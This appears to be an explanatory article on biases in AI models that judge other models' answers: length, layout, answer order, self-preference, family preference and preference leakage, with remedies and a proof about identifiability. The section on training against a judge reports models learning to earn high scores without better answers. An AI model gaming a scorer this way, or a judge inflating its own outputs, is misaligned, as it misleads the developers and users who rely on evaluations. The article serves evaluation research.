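If ties count as half a win, a score of +0.44 means the longer answer wins 72% of the time. With only 50 pairs, the length scores have a margin of error of up to ±0.28. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers, but Claude's slight preference for shorter ones could be chance. The scores also depend on the grading prompt. GPT-4o's score rose to +0.26 when Soumik asked it to reason step by step first.

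In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these by actual length, but they don't compare a text with a longer version of itself. Some readers may also find extra elaboration useful even when it adds no facts, so a tie isn't obviously the right verdict.

Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. The judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of these pairs, which shows that they don't ignore missing content. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would have scored 100%, so only the expanded pairs can separate attention to quality from a preference for length.

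Xu and colleagues controlled the content more tightly. They built short overviews of the Moon, each from six statements in a bank of true and false ones. The terse version only lists the statements, while the elaborated version adds a clause to each one that sounds authoritative but adds no information. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version in every pair with equal content, but it marked answers down when the researchers lengthened them with obvious filler.

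GPT-4o-mini was also one of Norman and colleagues' judges, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.010 with length. The two results are compatible because natural answers differ in many ways at once. Some long answers are thorough, some ramble, and some are long because the model misinterpreted the question. A judge can reward empty elaboration and penalize padding, and its verdicts may then show almost no overall relationship with length.

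Xu and colleagues' design comes closest of these to isolating length, because it keeps the true and false statements exactly the same. But the added clauses change the tone as well as the word count. The judge penalized filler, which suggests that it was responding to apparent substance rather than length itself, so a full test would need several kinds of added text.

Stronger judges are harder to mislead in this way. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues had 15 judges compare sets of 30 Moon answers and counted how many of the five fully correct ones ranked at the top. When answers were ranked by wins alone, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts put 56% of the correct ones there, partly because elaborated answers with errors ranked too high. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 identified all of them and showed little preference for elaboration, although the researchers tested Opus on only one set. Gemini 2.5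 Pro also identified all five on its single set, despite its clear preference for longer answers in Soumik's test. This is probably because Xu and colleagues' answers differed in how many statements were false, which gave a capable judge a better basis for choosing, while Soumik's pairs were meant to differ only in length.

### Detail that is wrong

Making answers equally long won't remove the problem if judges favour answers that seem more substantial. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, using judges that compare answers to questions about images. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the image doesn't show the name, while the other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although when answering the question itself, it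 had recognised that the name wasn't visible.

The researchers divided their test pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer. GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where they had, but on only 26.3% of the pairs where they had not, a difference of 59 points. The difference was still 44.6 points when the researchers used only pairs with answers of similar length. When they divided the pairs by length instead of information, the difference was 32.9 points.

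These figures probably reflect the difficulty of the task as well as bias. When the less informative answer is better, the judge has to notice a mistake in the image description, so even an unbiased judge might do worse on those pairs. GPT-4o also decided which answers were more informative, and the same assessment may have affected its judgments. But difficulty alone doesn't explain 26.3%, which is far below the 50% that guessing would give.

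Such pairs made up only 32% of the benchmark, so GPT-4o's overall accuracy was still 66.5%. With equal numbers of both kinds, it would have been about 56%. Removing the images reduced its accuracy by only one point. A judge can therefore look competent on a benchmark where the more detailed answer is usually better.

### Layout

Chatbots often format their answers with Markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik gave the judges the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and showed each of the 50 pairs in both orders so that position couldn't explain the result. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. If two models wrote the same content and only one used Markdown, that model would win 88% of the comparisons judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score was +0.76, and 55% of those judged by GPT-4o.

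Favouring Markdown may still be reasonable, since a numbered list is easier to follow than a paragraph when someone is installing software. The differences in scores between subjects support this. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time. For creative writing, Gemini's score fell to +0.25 and Claude's to 0, while GPT-4o favoured plain prose, with a score of −0.45.

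Soumik therefore had people compare 30 of the pairs, with the formatting displayed as a reader would see it. They chose Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The human figure comes from only two people, one of whom was Soumik, and they agreed on just 53% of the pairs. It is good evidence that a judge choosing Markdown 97% of the time favors it more than most readers do, but weaker evidence that a judge choosing it 73% of the time does.

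GPT-4o-mini also chose the Markdown version in every pair when Xu and colleagues varied only the format. To avoid this problem, Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging them. That would be a mistake when formatting is part of the task, for example if the user asked for a table.

### Order

Order is easier to isolate, because an evaluator can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts, across both orders, that favor the answer shown first. Among their judges, this bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

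Taken literally, 0.192 means that Qwen chose one position 69% of the time. This doesn't fit its *flip rate*: its verdict changed on only 18.9% of pairs when the answers swapped places. If we ignore ties, Qwen chose each position equally often on the other 81.1% of pairs, so it could have chosen one position at most 59.5% of the time, even if every flip went the same way. The published figure may be the difference between the two positions' shares, which is twice as large as either share's distance from 50%, or ties may have distorted it, so the flip rate is easier to interpret.

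Position bias is an average, so it can be low even when a judge favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. The flip rate also counts these cases. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs. Some of these flips were probably random, since its verdicts also varied more than most when the order stayed the same.

Order seems to matter most when the judge has trouble deciding. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was very accurate on JudgeBench, fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

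This may explain why other studies disagree about position bias. Soumik showed the judges two identical answers, found bias scores of at most 0.04 and called the bias negligible. But the judges could declare a tie, and two identical texts are easy to recognize as equally good. On 400 MT-Bench pairs in the same study, GPT-4o declared ties in 4% when it saw each pair once. The share rose to 21% when Soumik also counted pairs as ties if the verdict depended on the order.

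Xu and colleagues didn't allow ties, and found that GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second answer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first. Their fitted model implies that Sonnet would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time, although its flip rate on MT-Bench was only 4.1%. A judge can therefore appear to have almost no position bias on ordinary comparisons but still depend heavily on order when the answers are close in quality.

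### What swapping the order does

The usual remedy for the position effect is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. Suppose the log-odds of choosing answer A are 0.4 on merit, and the judge adds 1.0 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. When A comes first, its log-odds are 1.4 and the judge chooses it with a probability of 80%. When A comes second, its log-odds are −0.6 and the probability is 35%. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.4, so the position effect cancels exactly. Averaging the probabilities gives 58%, slightly closer to even than the 60% based on merit alone.

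If the judge returns only its choice, it will probably choose A the first time and B the second. Evaluators commonly record this as a tie. This rule is cautious, but it discards A's small advantage, and on test sets where one answer is clearly better it can turn correct verdicts into wrong ones. AlpacaEval instead shows each pair once, in a random order, which halves the number of judgments. This stops position from favouring either model on average but leaves individual verdicts as unreliable as before.

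Swapping the order of two answers doesn't correct a judge's preference for length or layout, because neither changes with position. Xu and colleagues tested swapping on five judges that favoured elaborated answers. Combining the verdicts from both orders identified 61% of the best answers, the same as without swapping.

### Perfectly repeatable and still biased

A judge can give nearly identical verdicts each time it is run and still be swayed by the order of the answers, so evaluators are mistaken when they take stable verdicts as a sign of quality, as they sometimes do. Norman and colleagues ran Qwen 3 8B repeatedly on MT-Bench with the sampling randomness turned off, and its agreement between runs was 0.992 (Krippendorff's alpha), the highest of the 17 judges in that test. But swapping the answers changed its verdicts on MT-Bench more often than those of any other judge in the test, and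 on JudgeBench it changed them on 36.7% of the pairs.

Repeating a judgment with the answers in the same order repeats any bias from that order. A judge that always picks the first answer agrees with itself perfectly across such repeats, but changes its verdict on every pair when the order changes. High repeatability can accompany strong bias because reliability is different from validity, though Norman and colleagues call the combination a paradox. A judge can also be repeatable and have little order bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had an agreement of 0.977 between runs and a flip rate of 3.5%.

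A judge that prefers elaborated answers can still pass both tests, because its preference stays the same when the comparison is repeated or the answers are swapped. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer in every pair, so its verdicts were completely stable. An evaluator can find this kind of bias only by changing the feature itself, for example by having the judge compare two versions of the same answer.

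### Training against a judge

A small bias in a scorer can become more serious when developers use the scorer to train a model. Suppose the score is quality plus a small bonus for elaboration. Ordinary answers may differ enough in quality that the bonus has little effect on their ranking. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, and adding confident clauses is much easier than learning more about the subject. The trained model's answers can then differ from those used to check the scorer.

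Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained on preferences lost the most places on the AlpacaEval leaderboard once scores were adjusted for answer length. One of them, whose answers were on average 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places as its score dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for length, though it doesn't show that anyone did so deliberately.

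Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared judges' and people's reactions more directly in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They trained small Qwen models to answer open-ended questions, using one of several scorers as the reward. One scorer, GRM-Llama-3B, was a reward model trained on human preferences, and its scores often followed length rather than content. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers from 1 to 5. Training with GRM-Llama-3B raised the 3B model's average grade from 3.59 to 3.99, above the 3.69 of a model more than twice its size without such training.

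Human raters, however, found that models trained this way wrote long, overly wordy answers. GPT-4's scores didn't reflect this problem, even though its grading prompt listed conciseness as a criterion. The researchers suspect that a preference for length inflated the scores. The model had learned to satisfy a different scorer, which supplied the training reward, rather than to exploit GPT-4 in particular. GPT-4 had a similar weakness, so it also rated the answers highly.

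A March 2026 study in which judges supplied the rewards also found that a model can learn to earn high scores without giving correspondingly better answers. Training against one judge and evaluating with another therefore protects a developer only to the extent that the two judges' biases differ. If both reward elaboration, the evaluation will show an improvement that readers may not see.

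## Do judges favour their own outputs?

The strongest models usually make the best judges, so evaluators often have a model grade its own answers alongside those of other models. A judge shows *self-preference* when it rates its own answers higher than their quality warrants, which raises its place in the ranking. A judge that picks its own answer isn't necessarily biased, though, because that answer may be better.

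### Merit, mistakes and bias

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separate deserved from undeserved preference. A judge compares its own answers with a rival's, and trusted labels show which answer is better each time. Let a be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better. The judge votes for a share m of these winning answers, and for a share u of its losing ones. Its bias is the share of votes it gives itself minus the share it deserves:

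bias = (1 − a) · u − a · (1 − m)

Here (1 − a) · u is *unearned credit*, from the judge's votes for its own answers when they are worse, and a · (1 − m) is *unrecognised merit*, from its votes against its own answers when they are better.

Suppose the judge's answer is better on 70 of 100 questions. The judge picks its own answer on 63 of those 70 and on 15 of the other 30. It picks itself 78 times when 70 would be correct, so its bias is 8 points, which is the 15 times it wrongly chose its own answer minus the 7 times it wrongly rejected it. If it had picked its own answer on only 55 of the 70, the bias would be 0, although it would still be choosing its own answer half the time when that answer was worse.

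The total also depends on how good the model is. A judge that votes by coin toss gives itself 50 votes out of 100. If it deserves 30, its bias is +20 points, and if it deserves 70, its bias is −20, although authorship plays no part in either case. Roytburg and colleagues therefore look only at u, the share of its own losing answers that the judge votes for. But u is also 50% for the coin-tossing judge, so it is evidence of self-preference only if it is higher than the share of other models' losing answers that the judge votes for.

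### Three explanations

The first influential study of the subject, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), lacked this comparison. They had models judge news summaries, including their own, and found that models could often recognise their own summaries. Models that were better at this also favoured their own summaries more, a relationship that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes as linear. This correlation suggested that recognition might cause the preference.

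Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed familiarity instead. They found that judges favour text with low *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−log π(y|x) / m)

where m is here the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 0.1, it is 10. A model tends to write text that it finds probable, so its own answers would benefit even if it had no idea who wrote them.

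A reader commenting on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives an explanation for self-preference that involves neither recognition nor style. A model that answers the same question twice often reaches the same conclusion, so a judge that compares an answer with its own will tend to accept one it wrote earlier.

### A control for ordinary mistakes

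Roytburg and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own wrong answers or just struggle with hard questions. They started with questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a rival's, and measured the probability that the judge would vote for its losing answer. Then they replaced that answer with one from another model that had lost to the same rival, and measured again. A judge that merely finds the question confusing should vote for the two losing answers about equally often, so the difference in probability is the judge's self-preference.

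Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, using 37,448 evaluation pairs in all. About half of the results remained statistically significant, and on average 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. They attribute the part that disappeared to the judges' uncertainty about questions they couldn't answer well themselves.

The results were reversed on news summaries, the task Panickssery and colleagues had used. On one dataset, GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries 49% of the time, 18 points less often than it voted for other models' worse summaries. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 disfavours itself, because the test used only 59 of its summaries and GPT-5 decided which were worse. The result still removes much of the support for the original finding.

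For other judges, a clear bias remained. The table shows five sizes of Qwen2.5 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| Judge | Votes for its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

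Without the control, the smallest and largest judges show fairly similar self-preference. With it, the largest shows about seven times as much as the smallest. The control matches answers only by whether they lost, so this difference could arise because larger models write more convincing wrong answers. However, the findings held up when the researchers compared each judge only with models of similar accuracy, and when the other model had given the same wrong answer as the judge. The second result counts against the explanation from the forum, because a judge that favoured only its own conclusion should favour the same conclusion from another model just as much.

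The 89.6% figure understates the remaining bias. It averages percentage reductions, and it counts judges that turned out to disfavour themselves as reductions of more than 100%. With those capped at 100%, the published figures average about 85%. The starting point also included every vote for a losing answer, so it was bound to contain many ordinary mistakes. The result is strong evidence against counting such votes as self-preference, but an excess of 19 points is still enough to distort a comparison.

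### Bias when a program knows the answer

Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference with rubrics whose criteria a program could check. They took the criteria that a model had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. Their measure is a ratio:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

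A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where each criterion is a software test. The error rates behind the ratios are more informative than the ratios themselves.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36 | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 17 | 6.0 |
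| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 13 | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 16 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 20 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1 | 0.8 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku wrongly passed the same share of their own failed programs. GPT-5's ratio is about twelve times as high as Claude Haiku's because GPT-5 made so few mistakes when judging other models' programs. Even so, GPT-5's bias is the largest in the table by either measure.

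The effect on GPT-5's overall score is modest, because it failed only 337 of 5,685 tests. GPT-5 as judge wrongly passed 128 of those failures, whereas it would have passed about six at its error rate for unrelated models. The 122 extra passes add roughly 2 points to its score, which matters mainly when the leading models have similar scores.

Some of GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot than those of weaker models. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared it with three other strong models, using only tests that both models had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failures as theirs. These ratios are imprecise, since each comparison covers fewer than 250 tests, but all three are clearly above 1.

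On IFEval's simple instructions, most ratios were close to 1. Only two of the twelve judges showed clear self-preference, with ratios of 1.08 and 1.30. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but its outputs had failed only 32 criteria, seven of which it wrongly judged as passed. These numbers are too small to tell whether it favours its own outputs.

These results don't conflict with those of Roytburg and colleagues, who criticise studies that count a judge's votes for its own losing answers without a comparison. Pombal and colleagues' ratio includes such a comparison. Both studies find little or no bias in many cases and substantial bias in some capable judges. The two studies also tested different models. Roytburg and colleagues mostly used judges from 2024 or earlier, so their average can't show how GPT-5 or its successors behave.

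Pombal and colleagues also tested recognition and familiarity on nine judges with downloadable weights. They asked each judge whether it had written an output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. That fits the recognition account, although something else, such as distinctive style, could cause both the recognition and the higher marks. Familiarity alone doesn't seem to explain the higher marks, because the ratio was still 1.48 when the researchers compared only programs with low perplexity for the judge.

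### Bias without an answer key

HealthBench has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges from different developers as the reference. They compared each judge's scores with this reference and subtracted the judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. The other ten judges changed their own scores by −2.1 to +2.6 points.

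GPT-5's bonus came from a small difference in error rates. As a judge, it wrongly passed 8.3% of the criteria that its own responses had failed according to the reference, compared with 5.4% for responses from unrelated models. A bonus of 4.6 points wouldn't reverse the 15-point lead over physicians that OpenAI reported on HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but it would be more than enough to explain why GPT-5.4 on its own scored 1.1 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

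Newer judges show a larger and more general effect. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from 1 (best) to 8, without seeing which model had written them. To control for the quality of the answer, they compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. The ranks in the table were calculated from the published win rates and bias figures.

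| Judge | Own rank for its answers | Other judges' average rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. The Qwen models still preferred most competitors' answers to their own, so a simple count of wins would have missed their bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself first almost every time, but the other judges already ranked it about second, so its difference could hardly have been larger than the 0.97 it got. That figure therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.94.

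Scores would also have been misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, but still ranked them above 93.7% of the competition. It evidently scored strictly in general, and more strictly for its competitors than for itself.

Removing the five grading criteria from the prompt hardly changed the average bias (1.26 positions), so the criteria didn't cause it. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

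Some of this may be deserved. A model that rates thorough answers highly will probably write thorough answers itself. If the other judges undervalue thoroughness, its high ratings of its own answers could be correct. Physicians' verdicts could help settle this, but Ansari and colleagues' physician review is still incomplete. However, the judges can't all be right about their own answers, because only one answer to each question can be the best, and the judges with the largest differences placed their own answers, on average, well above where the rest of the panel did.

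The research group Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is firmer evidence that judges overrate model output, but not that they favour their own, because the models might also have preferred another model's output.

### Do some judges disfavour themselves?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, reached a more mixed conclusion. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then judged pairs of equally good answers in both orders. Its self-preference was

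β = (share of pairs where it chose its own answer in both orders) − (the same share for a designated answer in pairs written by other models)

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, giving a β of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, giving a β of −0.23. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed no clear bias. Seven models often failed to pick the better answer even when the difference in quality was large, so their results mean little. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers and five disfavoured them.

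Yang and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's β and the quality of its answers, so better models weren't consistently fairer or more biased. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) nevertheless reports the study under the claim that advanced capability can worsen self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues' results are better evidence for that claim, at least within the Qwen2.5 family, where self-preference increased with model size.

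Yang and colleagues' method also has two weaknesses. First, the pairs may not be equal in quality, because GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap. Second, if a strong model and a weak one get the same score for an answer, the strong model's answer is probably somewhat better, so a fair judge would seem to favour itself if it is strong and disfavour itself if it is weak. On a sample chosen to be difficult, three human experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the classification of pairs 79.8% of the time.

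The baseline doesn't remove a preference for a particular style either, although the researchers say it does. In each pair of answers from other models, both answers take a turn as the designated one. A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders chooses exactly one of them, so the baseline is always half the judge's rate of consistent verdicts, whatever style it prefers. A judge that writes and prefers long answers would therefore have a high β even if authorship had no effect on its verdicts.

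Neither weakness explains why Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong model, usually chose the other answer. Yet Pombal and colleagues found that the same model was 1.8 times as likely to mark a failed software test as passed when the output was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. A judge can apparently favour its own outputs on one kind of task and other models' outputs on another, so evaluators need to measure the bias on the material they want to grade.

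### Hiding names and adding labels

Hiding the models' names, an obvious precaution, did not reduce self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' study. The judges favoured their own outputs in the main experiment, where the names were hidden. When the researchers showed them the names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions.

Chae and colleagues found that telling a judge which answer is its own has a very different effect. To remove differences in writing style, they had ten models choose 20 story elements, such as events and character traits, from a list of 200. Other people had already written the descriptions, so the models contributed only the selection. Each model made 30 selections, and all ten scored every selection from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

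Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also scored its selections highly. Chae and colleagues excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, then controlled for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points.

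Although the average bias was near 0, some judges probably favoured their own selections while others disfavoured theirs, because the bias had a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.6 points in a further analysis that let it vary between judges. The task also removed the wording that might let a judge recognise its own text. The result shows that self-preference can disappear when there is no prose to judge, but most evaluations involve prose.

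The researchers next took selections that the judge had scored about equally. They labelled each one as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and half the labels were false.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Six raised the scores of these selections and lowered those of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised the scores of its "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of the others. With research proposals, scored out of 10, the "own" label added 0.20 points to the overall score but slightly reduced the score for feasibility.

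The two studies' results may differ because Ansari and colleagues showed model names. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" identifies an answer as the judge's own only if the judge can recognise that name as its own, which it may not do reliably. The phrase "your own selection" identifies the answer without relying on a name. Grading prompts should not ask a model to review "your previous answer", since that phrase alone could raise the score.

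### Model families

Judges also tend to favour answers from their own family, meaning models from the same developer. These models often share training data and methods, so they may write alike and apply similar standards. Ansari and colleagues' study included two models from each developer. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, and the researchers say it can't separate family preference from self-preference.

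But the published averages allow an estimate. Let s be the bonus a judge gives its own answer and f the bonus it gives its sibling's answer, both compared with the six judges from other families. The family figure is the average of the two, so (s + f)/2 = 1.27. The self-preference figure compares a judge with seven others, one of which is the sibling, so s − f/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives s ≈ 1.39 and f ≈ 1.16. The sibling's bonus is over 80% as large as the judge's bonus for itself, so replacing a model with its sibling as the judge would remove little of the bias.

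Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern on software tests, though their figures are inconsistent about its size. In one comparison, GPT-5 passed failed outputs from its relative gpt-oss-120B about 12 times as often as those from unrelated models, while another comparison implies a ratio of about 4. Other families showed much weaker effects. On HealthBench, Llama judges were less likely to pass failed outputs from their own family than those from other models.

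*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that handle images as well as text. Among models built on Qwen, the bias was positive in nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a related model. This suggests that judges favour related models, but if positive and negative results were equally likely, nine or more of the 12 would be positive about 7% of the time.

### Preference leakage

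A judge may also favour models trained on its outputs. Developers often train a new model on answers from a stronger one. If the stronger model later judges the new one, it may score the new model's answers too highly because they resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) called this *preference leakage*.

According to Tech Times, a judge can favour a model trained on data generated by the judge itself, by its ancestor or descendant, or by another model in the same family. Suppose a developer trains model A on answers from GPT-5 and model B on answers from people. If GPT-5 then rates A higher, the developer can't tell whether A is better or just more like GPT-5. Hiding the models' names doesn't help, since the resemblance is in the text.

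Evaluators can avoid using a judge from the same family as the model being judged, but preference leakage is harder to rule out because most developers don't disclose where their training data came from. Leakage may also make self-preference look smaller than it is. Pombal and colleagues exclude a judge's known relatives from the comparison group, but they can't exclude every model trained on its answers. If the judge overrates those models too, the comparison group's scores rise and the ratio falls.

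### Panels and other remedies

The simplest remedy for a judge that favours its own outputs is to use a panel of several judges, which Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024. If the scores of n judges are averaged, a bonus that only one judge gives shrinks to 1/n of its size. In a majority vote of five, one biased judge changes the verdict only when the other four are evenly split.

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of the largest judge from each of five model families, which decided by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio dropped from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's failures and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet's. The ratio of 4.2 isn't necessarily due to self-preference, because GPT-5 has only one vote and at least two other judges must have accepted the same failure. Those judges may have accepted it because GPT-5's failures are subtle, or because judges share some mistakes. On IFEval,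 the panel's effects were too uncertain to show a benefit for any single model.

The researchers also conclude that a panel needs accurate members above all to reduce self-preference. Their analysis doesn't support this. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, which doesn't show how their combined vote behaves, and more accurate members had higher ratios. Accuracy is a good reason to choose a judge, but an accurate judge can still favour its own outputs.

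Self-preference can affect the ranking even in a large panel. Across Ansari and colleagues' eight judges, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Leaving out each model's ranking of its own answers changes the averages to 4.67 and 4.47, which puts Claude Sonnet 5 ahead. An evaluator can make this correction from the existing rankings. Because judges also strongly favour other models from the same developer, it makes sense to leave out those rankings too. Neither step corrects for preference leakage, which can affect how a judge ranks models from any developer.

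Changes to the grading prompt have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four judges with a strong bias. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict is a less reliable way to reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped in some cases but increased self-preference in others, particularly for Qwen models. When Pombal and colleagues increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. Part of that rise may be arithmetic, because the ratio's denominator shrinks when the judge makes fewer mistakes on other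 models' answers. But the extra reasoning evidently did less to correct its mistakes about its own answers.

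## Can a judge's errors be corrected without human labels?

Even an evaluator who knows that a judge favours long answers can't estimate the strength of this preference from the judge's ordinary comparisons and then subtract it. Xu and colleagues prove that this is true however many comparisons the evaluator collects.

### Why comparisons can't separate quality from length bias

The natural approach is to add bias terms to the Bradley-Terry model. If the judge sees answer 1 first and answer 2 second, the probability that it prefers answer 1 is

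P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ)

Here θ is the quality of an answer and x is its length, or any other feature that might sway the judge. The number c is how strongly the judge prefers that feature, and κ is how strongly it prefers whichever answer comes first.

Suppose we have values of θ and c that fit the verdicts. Now choose any number δ, add δx to the quality of every answer and subtract δ from c. Leaving out κ, the expression in brackets becomes

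(θ₁ + δx₁) − (θ₂ + δx₂) + (c − δ)(x₁ − x₂) = θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂)

The δ terms cancel, so the new values predict exactly the same probabilities as the old ones, and no verdict can be evidence for one set over the other. Comparisons can determine each answer's apparent quality, θ + cx, but not how much of that quality is real.

For example, suppose a long answer has an apparent score of 2 and a short one has an apparent score of 1. The long answer may be better by 1 and the judge unbiased, or the answers may be equally good and the judge may add 1 for length. Either way, the long answer would be expected to win 73% of the time.

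Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. They fixed c at different values, refitted the qualities each time, and measured how much worse the model fitted. The fit never got worse, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

AlpacaEval's length correction can estimate an effect of length, which this proof seems to rule out, because it gives each model one strength for all instructions instead of a separate quality for each answer, and a model's answers vary in length. In effect, it assumes that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, apart from differences in how hard the instructions are. The truncated answers that Dubois and colleagues used to exploit the correction violated this assumption.

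### Order and paired versions

The proof doesn't apply to position bias because an evaluator can change an answer's position without changing the answer. Suppose the long answer wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, which correspond to log-odds of 2 and 0. Their average, 1, is the gap in apparent quality, and half their difference, also 1, is the position bias.

An evaluator can measure length bias in the same way if they can change an answer's length without changing its quality. In a *paired rendering*, the judge compares a short and a long version of the same content. The two quality terms cancel, leaving only the length bias c and the position bias κ, and showing the pair in both orders removes κ. If the judge then prefers the long version 73% of the time, c is 1.

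Xu and colleagues tested this with 8 to 40 pieces of content, each in a terse and an elaborated version. When their model treated the two versions as unrelated answers, every value of c fitted equally well. When it gave both versions the same quality, moving c by up to 1 from its best value lowered the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by as much as 10.8 with 8 pieces of content and 172.7 with 40. A drop of about 2 is usually enough to reject a value of c.

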